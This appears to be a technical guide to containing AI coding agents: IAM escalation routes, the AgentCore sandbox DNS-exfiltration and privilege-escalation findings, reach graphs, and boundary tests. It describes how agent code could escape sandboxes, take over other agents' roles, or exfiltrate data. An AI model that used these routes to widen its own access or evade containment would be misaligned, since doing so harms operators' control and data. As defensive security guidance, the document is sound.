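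Most coding jobs never call the cluster itself, so an administrator can also stop Kubernetes from placing its own access token in those pods.

### Permissions that defeat a narrow role

Even a role with a short policy can let an agent take control of the account. AWS checks each request against the permissions of the identity that makes it, so the limits on the agent's role don't apply when the agent gets another identity to act for it.

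| Permission | What the agent's code could do with it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Assume other roles (`sts:AssumeRole`) | Take on any role whose trust policy accepts the agent's | List the permitted roles by name, or allow none |
| Pass a role (`iam:PassRole`) and start a machine or function | Start a machine with a stronger role and use that role from it | Let the launcher start machines |
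| Edit policies (for example, `iam:PutRolePolicy`) | Widen its own role, or any other role it can use | Keep policy changes with a person or a reviewed pipeline |
| Read every secret (`secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` on all secrets) | Find passwords and keys for other systems | Name the one secret the task needs |
| Change existing code or run commands on existing machines (for example, `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode`) | Run code under the role of that function or machine | Limit it to resources whose roles are no stronger |

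A permissions boundary blocks one of these routes. If it excludes reading secrets, an agent that edits its own identity policy still can't read them, as long as it can't also change the boundary. But the boundary doesn't apply to a role that the agent assumes or passes to a machine, which has its own boundary or none.

Some agents have to create roles, such as those that write infrastructure code. An administrator can allow this but require every new role to carry a specified boundary. The agent then can't create a role with more permissions than the boundary allows, although it may still be able to use more powerful roles that already exist.

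### The AgentCore Code Interpreter

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter runs Python, JavaScript and shell commands for an agent inside a Firecracker virtual machine. A customer can attach an execution role, and code in the machine can get the role's temporary credentials from a local metadata service. The customer also chooses a network mode. AWS originally described Sandbox mode as completely isolated, with no external access.

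Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that Sandbox mode still answered DNS lookups for public names (BeyondTrust, 2026). They got an interactive shell inside the sandbox by sending commands in the DNS replies and putting data into the names that the interpreter looked up. In a demonstration with made-up data, they used the interpreter's role to find a storage bucket and copied out files of customer records, API keys and revenue figures.

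The DNS lookups let an attacker send data out, but the role determined which data the attacker could reach. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every storage bucket and secret in the account and had full access to its DynamoDB databases. An administrator could also easily attach a role meant for another component. AgentCore roles trust the service as a whole, so the interpreter can use a role written for the Gateway. The Gateway may need to read secrets, so its role could give the interpreter access it doesn't need.

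#### AWS's response

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but later rolled it back, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. In a statement included in BeyondTrust's article of 16 March 2026, AWS said that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode resolved names so that code could use its S3 storage service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* also reported that AWS considered the behaviour intended.

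That statement explains why the sandbox resolved the names of AWS's storage servers, but not why it resolved every other name on the internet. AWS blocked the technique in mid-April, and BeyondTrust now says data can no longer leave this way. AWS's *Resource management* currently describes Sandbox mode as giving limited access to AWS services, including S3.

Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same DNS route and reported it to AWS in November 2025. It argues that customers often attach powerful roles to these interpreters because they trust the word "sandbox". That is plausible, but Unit 42 gives no figures for how often this happens.

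Even with DNS lookups blocked, code in the interpreter can still read whatever its role permits and return it as ordinary output. The agent may then show that output to the person who sent the hostile instructions.

#### From one agent to the others

In a second article, Unit 42 examined the roles that the starter toolkit created for the agents themselves. The toolkit allowed several actions on all resources of a given type in the account. An agent with such a role could:

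- download any container image in the account's registry, including other agents' code
- read and change the stored conversations of other agents
- run code in any interpreter, under that interpreter's role
- start any other agent

An attacker needed an identifier to reach another agent's conversations. Unit 42 found one in a file inside that agent's container image, which the role could download. Running code in another interpreter is an example of the last row in the table of dangerous permissions. Even if the agent's own role can't access the customer database, the agent can reach it through any interpreter in the account that has access.

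AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* now directs users to a newer tool, but roles the old toolkit created keep their permissions until somebody changes them.

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes two further ways to reach a stronger role. Somebody with permission to pass roles and create an interpreter can choose the new interpreter's role. Somebody with only the `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` permission can run commands as root in the virtual machine of an existing agent that accepts IAM logins, and read the credentials of the agent's role. These commands bypass the model and its safety checks. Any policy that grants all AgentCore actions includes this permission, as does AWS's ready-made full-access policy.

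BeyondTrust recommends an organisation-wide policy that denies this permission to all but a short list of identities. It also recommends creating interpreters without a role if their code never calls AWS. The virtual machine then has no role credentials for a script to steal, so this is the safest choice for an agent that only analyses user-supplied data.

These attacks are also hard to see in the logs. By default, AWS's CloudTrail log records that somebody created an interpreter or passed a role to it, but not that somebody ran code in it. If an administrator turns on additional event types, CloudTrail also records each call to run code and who made it, but not the code itself. Other logs can record the code. AWS creates one automatically for agents, but the customer has to set one up for interpreters.

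### Separate accounts

A narrow role protects production systems only while every policy that affects it is correct. In a busy account, hundreds of roles and resource policies may affect the role, and engineers change them constantly. A separate cloud account for agents reduces the damage a mistake can do.

Suppose the company runs the overnight agent with the starter toolkit's default role. If the agent runs in the same account as the company's production systems, it can read the production secrets. In an account that contains only test data and agent jobs, the role permits the same actions, but the agent can read only test secrets.

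Within one AWS account, a permission in either the identity policy or the resource's policy is usually enough, but a request from one account to another needs permission from both accounts, according to AWS's *Identity-based policies and resource-based policies*. An agent that becomes administrator of its own account therefore still can't use resources in the production account unless somebody there has granted access.

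The company can also limit permissions across the whole agent account with a service control policy, which applies to any roles the agent creates as well as the one it started with. These policies don't cover the management account, from which the company runs its organisation (Barking Iguana, *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*), so agents should never run there.

Some common links between accounts undo the separation:

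| Link | How the agent gets across |
|---|---|
| A production role that trusts the agent account | It assumes the role. If the trust policy names the whole account, an administrator of that account can let any identity in it do so |
| A production bucket, secret or key whose policy admits the agent account | It reads or uses that resource directly |
| Production passwords stored in the agent account | It logs in with them, and the cloud provider never checks a role |
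| A private network that joins the two accounts | It connects to internal services that trust any machine on the network |
| A pipeline that deploys code or container images from the agent account | Its code runs in production under the pipeline's or the service's role |
| A person's sign-in that covers both accounts | It uses the saved login, if it runs under that person's user account |

The cloud profile on a developer's laptop may hold a login that works for every account she can use. If the agent runs as her user (UID 1000), it can use that login too, so giving the agent a separate cloud account doesn't keep it out of her other accounts.

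A pipeline link is often necessary because the agent's fixes have to reach production. The company can set the pipeline to accept only commits that a person has approved, and to rebuild the images in an account the agent can't change.

Extra accounts also take work, because somebody has to set them up, copy suitable test data into them and keep real customer records out of that data. This is worthwhile for an agent that can run any code, since nobody can list in advance what that code will do. An agent that only reads one public dataset may need no more than a narrow role.

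### Key policies that exclude the agent

The company's release-signing key needs stricter protection than its test data. Suppose the company keeps the key in AWS Key Management Service (KMS). The signing service runs under its own role and calls KMS for each signature.

KMS keys are an exception to the usual rule about resource policies. According to AWS's documentation, each key has a key policy that must explicitly allow access, so a permission in an identity policy is not enough. The default key policy weakens this protection by giving access to the account as a whole, which lets identity policies in that account grant use of the key. A role with permission for all KMS actions could then sign a release, even though nobody meant it to.

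The company can write the key policy so that each identity gets only what it needs:

| Identity | What the key policy allows |
|---|---|
| Signing service's role | Sign, and read the public key |
| Key administrator's role | Change the policy and disable the key |
| Agent's role and all others | Nothing, with an explicit deny on signing |

A policy that denies signing to every role except the signing service's is safer than one that denies it only to the agent's role. Under the second policy, a script that assumes a different role may be able to sign.

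The administrator's role must be protected just as carefully, because whoever can change the key policy can remove the deny statement. The agent must also be unable to assume the signing service's role or change the service's code. Placing the key and the signing service in an account without agents protects them even if an agent becomes administrator of its own account.

Whoever writes the policy should check that the administrator's access works before removing the default. Advanced Web's *IAM policy evaluation logic explained with examples* (2020) warns that people can lock themselves out of a key and have to ask AWS support to restore control.

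## A separated deployment, worked through and tested

Separate users, virtual machines, brokers, signers and cloud accounts each keep some assets out of the agent's reach, but a forgotten credential can expose them again. The developer can find out what the agent can still reach by drawing her identities and assets as a graph and following every connection from the agent.

### Reach as a graph

The graph's nodes are identities, such as user 1000 or a cloud role, and assets, such as a key or a database. An edge from an identity to an asset means that the identity can read, change or call it. If the asset is a credential, whoever reaches it also gains the edges of the identity it belongs to. The developer can compute the agent's reach as follows:

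1. Start with the identity that the agent's code runs under.
2. Add everything that this identity can read, change or call.
3. For each credential just added, add everything that its identity can read, change or call.
4. Repeat step 3 until it adds nothing new.

Security engineers used such graphs long before coding agents existed. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied them to identity snowball attacks, in which an attacker takes over one machine and uses the privileges of the people logged in there to attack other machines. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) describes blocking a few edges so that most starting points no longer lead to anything valuable, whereas a developer running an agent already knows the starting point.

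An agent can call a broker without being able to do everything the broker's key allows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts as an agent's blast radius only what a mistake or compromise can reach before it needs a new authorization decision. So if the broker pushes only to branches whose names start with `agent/`, the agent's edge leads to those branches, not to the key. If the broker approves every request, the edge leads to everything the key opens.

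### Ten assets and five separations

The following is a constructed example. The developer's agent fixes tests, pushes commits and publishes releases from her laptop. At first, it runs under her account and uses her cloud role. The graph has these edges:

| Identity or credential | What it gives access to |
|---|---|
| User 1000 | Source code, a local database without a password, the developer's SSH key, the agent's push key, the release-signing key and a cloud profile |
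| Developer's SSH key | Company servers and the company's other repositories |
| Agent's push key | The company's other repositories |
| Cloud profile, through its role | Test data and production secrets |
| Production secrets | Production database |

There are ten assets, not counting the cloud profile, which matters only for what its role can do. The agent reaches the source code, the local database and the three keys directly. It uses the keys and the cloud profile to reach the company servers, the other repositories, the test data and the production secrets. Those secrets include a password for the production database, so the agent reaches all ten assets.

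The developer now adds one separation at a time and keeps the earlier ones:

| Separation added | What changes | What leaves the agent's reach | Assets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything runs as user 1000 with one cloud role | Nothing | 10 |
| Separate user | The agent runs as user 1002, with its own clone and copies of the push key, signing key and cloud profile | Developer's SSH key, company servers | 8 |
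| Virtual machine | The machine contains only the agent's files and can't connect to the laptop's services | Local database | 7 |
| Broker | A program on the laptop holds the push key and pushes only to `agent/` branches of one repository | Push key, other repositories | 5 |
| Separate signer | A service on another machine holds the only copy of the signing key and signs only tested, approved releases | Release-signing key | 4 |
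| Separate cloud account | The agent's new role can read a copy of the test data and nothing else | Production secrets, production database | 2 |

The agent keeps the source code and the test data because it needs them. It can also still request pushes and signatures.

The separations overlap, so the virtual machine would have put the SSH key and the company servers out of the agent's reach even without a separate user. The agent can still reach the other repositories until the developer adds the broker, because its push key opens them just as her own key does. The local and production databases also have equal weight in the count, so if the production database matters most, the separate cloud account should come first.

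One missing edge can make the result wrong. Suppose an administrator stored a backup of the signing key among the production secrets. The agent could still read the key after the developer moved it to the signer, and would keep that access until the separate cloud account was in place. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests AI systems on cloud security questions, considers an underestimate worse than an overestimate because it gives low priority to the asset that matters most. It adds that trust between cloud accounts is among the connections least likely to appear in any single interface.

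The developer can also compute what the agent would reach if a boundary failed. If it escaped the virtual machine and became root on the laptop, it would reach nine of the ten assets, even with all five separations in place. Her SSH key, her own cloud profile and the broker's push key are all on the laptop. The agent would not reach the signing key, as long as none of her credentials gives access to the signer's machine.

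### Layouts for three settings

Few agents need all five separations. The table gives the smallest layout that keeps valuable credentials away from the agent in three common settings.

| Setting | Smallest adequate layout | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | The whole harness in a virtual machine or under its own user, with one clone, throwaway credentials and limited network access; the developer reads and pushes the commits | The clone, the harness's login to its model provider, and her own account if she runs the agent's code without reading it |
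| Shared build server | A new virtual machine for each job, an agent container without secrets, a later stage that checks and makes the agent's changes, and release signing elsewhere | Code that the job can read, harmful changes that reviewers miss, and tokens elsewhere on the same machine |
| Hosted agent for many customers | A new virtual machine for each customer's session, a broker outside it with credentials for that customer only, and a cloud account without other production systems | That customer's data and permitted actions, and other customers if the hypervisor or broker has a flaw |

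#### A developer's laptop

A developer who pushes the commits herself doesn't need a broker. If she publishes releases, she should still keep the signing key off the laptop, because an agent that escapes its virtual machine or separate account could reach it. A separate account, unlike a virtual machine, still leaves local services without a password exposed to the agent.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a lighter arrangement for open-source maintainers, in which Claude Code runs under the maintainer's own account. A wrapper removes inherited credentials from the environment, a sandbox blocks reads outside the project, permission rules restrict Claude Code's own tools, and the maintainer has to confirm actions that other people will see. The GitHub command-line tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can use the tool's token but can't read it. The network rules don't filter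 that tool either, so the confirmation prompt is the main control on what the agent does with it. Apache Magpie acknowledges that a disguised command can avoid the prompt.

Claude Code can also mask a credential by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder that a proxy replaces with the real value, much as Docker Sandboxes does. Anthropic warns that if the developer doesn't list the hosts for a masked credential, the proxy sends the real value to every host on the sandbox's allowlist. On macOS, the sandbox blocks masked files entirely, so tools that need them don't work inside it.

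#### A shared build server

Build servers often hold credentials for publishing packages and deploying code. NHIMG, a group that advises on machine identities, cites a finding that 59 per cent of the compromised machines in a major 2025 supply-chain attack were build runners rather than personal workstations.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an action on GitHub's build service normally shares one trust domain, including secrets in environment variables. GitHub's system for agents puts the model token in a proxy and the tool credentials in a gateway. Each runs in its own container, and the agent's container has neither the token nor the credentials. The agent can only propose changes to the repository. After it exits, a later stage checks the type and number of proposed changes, removes secrets and unwanted links, and passes on only what the rules allow, for example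 at most three pull requests.

GitHub mounts the virtual machine's whole filesystem read-only in the agent's container so that compilers and scripts still work, and hides selected paths by covering them with empty directories. The agent can still read secrets in any path that isn't covered. GitHub also assumes that the runner's kernel and container software are secure. An agent that exploited a flaw in either could reach the tokens in the proxy and the gateway, which run on the same machine.

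#### A hosted agent for many customers

Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* warns that if customers share a container, settings and memory files can leak from one customer's session into another's. It recommends giving each customer separate working and settings directories and separate network rules. Separate directories prevent accidental mixing, but if the sessions share a user ID, a script in one session can still read another's files, so an agent with a shell needs a separate environment for each customer.

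Like the broker on the laptop, this broker should identify its caller from the session, not from the request. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026), written for the cloud company Vercel, recommends giving a support agent a tool that works only on one customer's data instead of one that accepts a customer number, because hostile text could change the number.

Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code applies the same idea to Git. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the sandbox has only a limited credential for a proxy, which checks each push and adds the real token.

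### Boundary tests

The graph is only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of her settings, so she also has to test the boundaries. She should start by putting one dummy credential in her home directory, where the agent should not be able to read it, and another in the clone. One of them can be a valid AWS key for an identity with no permissions, so that the cloud account's log records any attempt to use it. Each dummy contains a distinctive string, so she can search transcripts, commits and network logs to see whether the one in the clone has leaked.

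She then runs a set of attempts from the place where the agent's code runs:

| Attempt | Correct result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dummy in her home directory | Fails | A mount or file permission is too broad |
| Connect to her `ssh-agent` or the container daemon | Fails | The agent can log in as her, or become root |
| Request credentials from the metadata service | Fails | The agent can use the machine's role |
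| Look up an unlisted name and connect to an unlisted host | Both fail | Data can leave by that route |
| Change the harness's protected settings | Fails | The agent may be able to widen its own permissions |
| Push to the main branch through the broker | Refused | The broker's rules are too broad |
| Request a signature for a commit that failed its tests | Refused | The signer relies on the agent's word |
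| Assume a production role | Refused | A production account trusts the agent's role |
| Install a package and push to an `agent/` branch | Succeeds | The agent can't do its work |

An attempt can also fail for the wrong reason, such as a misspelled path or a broken network connection, so the developer should confirm that she can read the dummy from her own account. The last row of the table is a similar check for the network. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* also requires that approved routes work and forbidden ones fail, and it recommends testing in a disposable environment without production credentials.

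A tester can also easily test the wrong process. In Claude Code, commands the user types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic advises asking Claude to run the test commands. If Claude asks to retry a failed command without the sandbox, the user should refuse.

Such tests can run automatically. claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes a command that runs 18 pass-or-fail checks and, if all pass, 10 escape attempts. The command reports an error if any check fails or any escape succeeds, so a build system can stop there. The runner in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* checks that its sandbox is available and working when it runs a job.

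#### Inventories and repeated tests

Some paths are hard to find from inside, so an administrator also needs to take an inventory from outside. It should list the agent's mounts, sockets, groups, `sudo` rules and environment variables, the extra tool servers the harness starts, the cloud roles the agent can use or assume, and every resource policy that grants those roles access. Each entry that gives access becomes an edge in the graph. Apache Magpie recommends a quarterly audit of tool servers installed for the user's whole account, because their tokens are available in every project.

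The developer should repeat the tests and the inventory after every configuration change, including software upgrades, because an upgrade could open a security gap. Two Claude Code updates closed such gaps. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the developer had turned them off in her own settings. Before version 2.1.284, the sandbox's proxy would connect to an allowed hostname even if it resolved to a local address. Apache Magpie's *RFC AI 0002* includes a verification procedure to follow after each upgrade.

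#### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test shows only that the attempted paths were closed at the time. An agent that fails a DNS lookup may still be able to reach a socket that nobody tried, and one that is refused a role may still have access to a bucket whose policy admits it directly. There are too many combinations of files, services and permissions to try them all, but a single successful attempt shows a gap in the boundary.

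Tests from inside can also miss the write-back problem, in which a trusted program outside later runs a file that the agent was allowed to write. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security found this problem in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Those machines could still have blocked every attempt to open a forbidden file. To catch the problem, the tester has to change a file from inside, run the developer's usual tools outside and watch what they execute.

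### Operating costs

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. Developers were therefore interrupted less, but the company didn't say how it measured the figure or whether fewer harmful actions got through.

Much of the difficulty with separation comes from tools that stop working. According to Anthropic's documentation, Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers cannot connect from inside it, and several cloud and code-hosting tools may fail on macOS. The usual remedy is to run the command outside the sandbox, which gives that command the developer's full access. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists such failures, including an unreachable `ssh-agent` and a missing Docker daemon. Each fix loosens a setting and so can add an edge to the graph.

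The delay depends on the workload. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* says that programs that constantly open and close files may run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor. Anthropic also estimates that a small container costs about $0.05 an hour, while one long agent session can use several dollars' worth of model tokens. So for most hosted agents, the computing cost of separation is small compared with the cost of the model.

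*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) models the time that services spend crossing trust boundaries. It finds that putting a highly privileged identity behind a stricter boundary adds little delay if other services seldom call it. This applies to a release signer, but not to a database that the tests query thousands of times.

Permissions can also be too narrow for the agent to do good work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a year of internal deployments in which agents with narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes cause serious damage. It suggests letting the agent read widely and having a separate, narrower identity make approved changes. Broad read access works for build logs and backup reports, but not for files that contain credentials, because an agent that can read a credential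 can use it.

These drawbacks tempt people to mount the real credentials again. When a release is late and the build can't find a key, mounting the home directory takes a minute, while writing a broker rule may take an afternoon. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, written for the security company Pillar, Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandbox products and found that every type of isolation could fail. Even a sandbox that works doesn't protect credentials mounted inside it.

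A company can reduce the pressure by making the safe route quick. It could have a limited test credential ready for each common task, and require every exception to have an owner and an expiry date. If developers keep requesting the same exception, the layout probably doesn't fit their work and should be changed.

### NVIDIA's and Vercel's recommendations

NVIDIA and Vercel start from different threats. NVIDIA's security testers rank controls by the attacks they have seen. Besides its mandatory limits on network access and writes, NVIDIA recommends using a separate kernel, injecting credentials for each task, and destroying and recreating sandboxes regularly, for example every week. Old sandboxes accumulate source code and cached credentials, which make a later break-in more valuable to an attacker.

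Ubl and Arora rank whole architectures by which components can reach the secrets, with an agent that has no boundaries at the bottom. A proxy that adds credentials to requests ranks just above it, because it stops code from copying a secret but not from misusing it. Running the harness and the code it generates on separate machines ranks higher, and combining that separation with the proxy ranks highest.

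NVIDIA and Vercel disagree most clearly about where to put the harness. NVIDIA recommends running the whole development environment inside the sandbox, including hooks and tool servers, because attackers can use any part left outside. Vercel's Ubl and Arora recommend keeping the harness outside, because code in a shared sandbox can steal the harness's credentials. NVIDIA's advice suits a laptop, where a harness outside the sandbox usually has the developer's full access. On a hosted service, the operator can give the harness its own machine and few permissions, so Vercel's advice suits that case. An operator can satisfy both by confining the harness in one sandbox and the generated code in another.

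NVIDIA's advice on approvals is harder to apply. NVIDIA says each exception needs a new approval, because an attacker could reuse an old one, but also warns that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. It therefore suggests allowing ordinary work in the project without approval, blocking access to the most sensitive files, and asking for approval only in the remaining cases. That can work if those cases are rare, which a company can check by counting its prompts.

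Neither Vercel nor NVIDIA publishes measurements that compare its recommended layout with a simpler one. Vercel sells a sandbox for generated code and a computing service for harnesses, and its article recommends them by name. The article's claim that compatibility problems are why few people use desktop sandboxes is plausible, given the failures that Anthropic lists, but the article gives no figures, and the claim supports the case for buying a cloud service. NVIDIA's guidance doesn't promote an NVIDIA sandbox product, although the company profits from the wider use of AI agents. A company can build either layout with open-source software such as gVisor or Firecracker.
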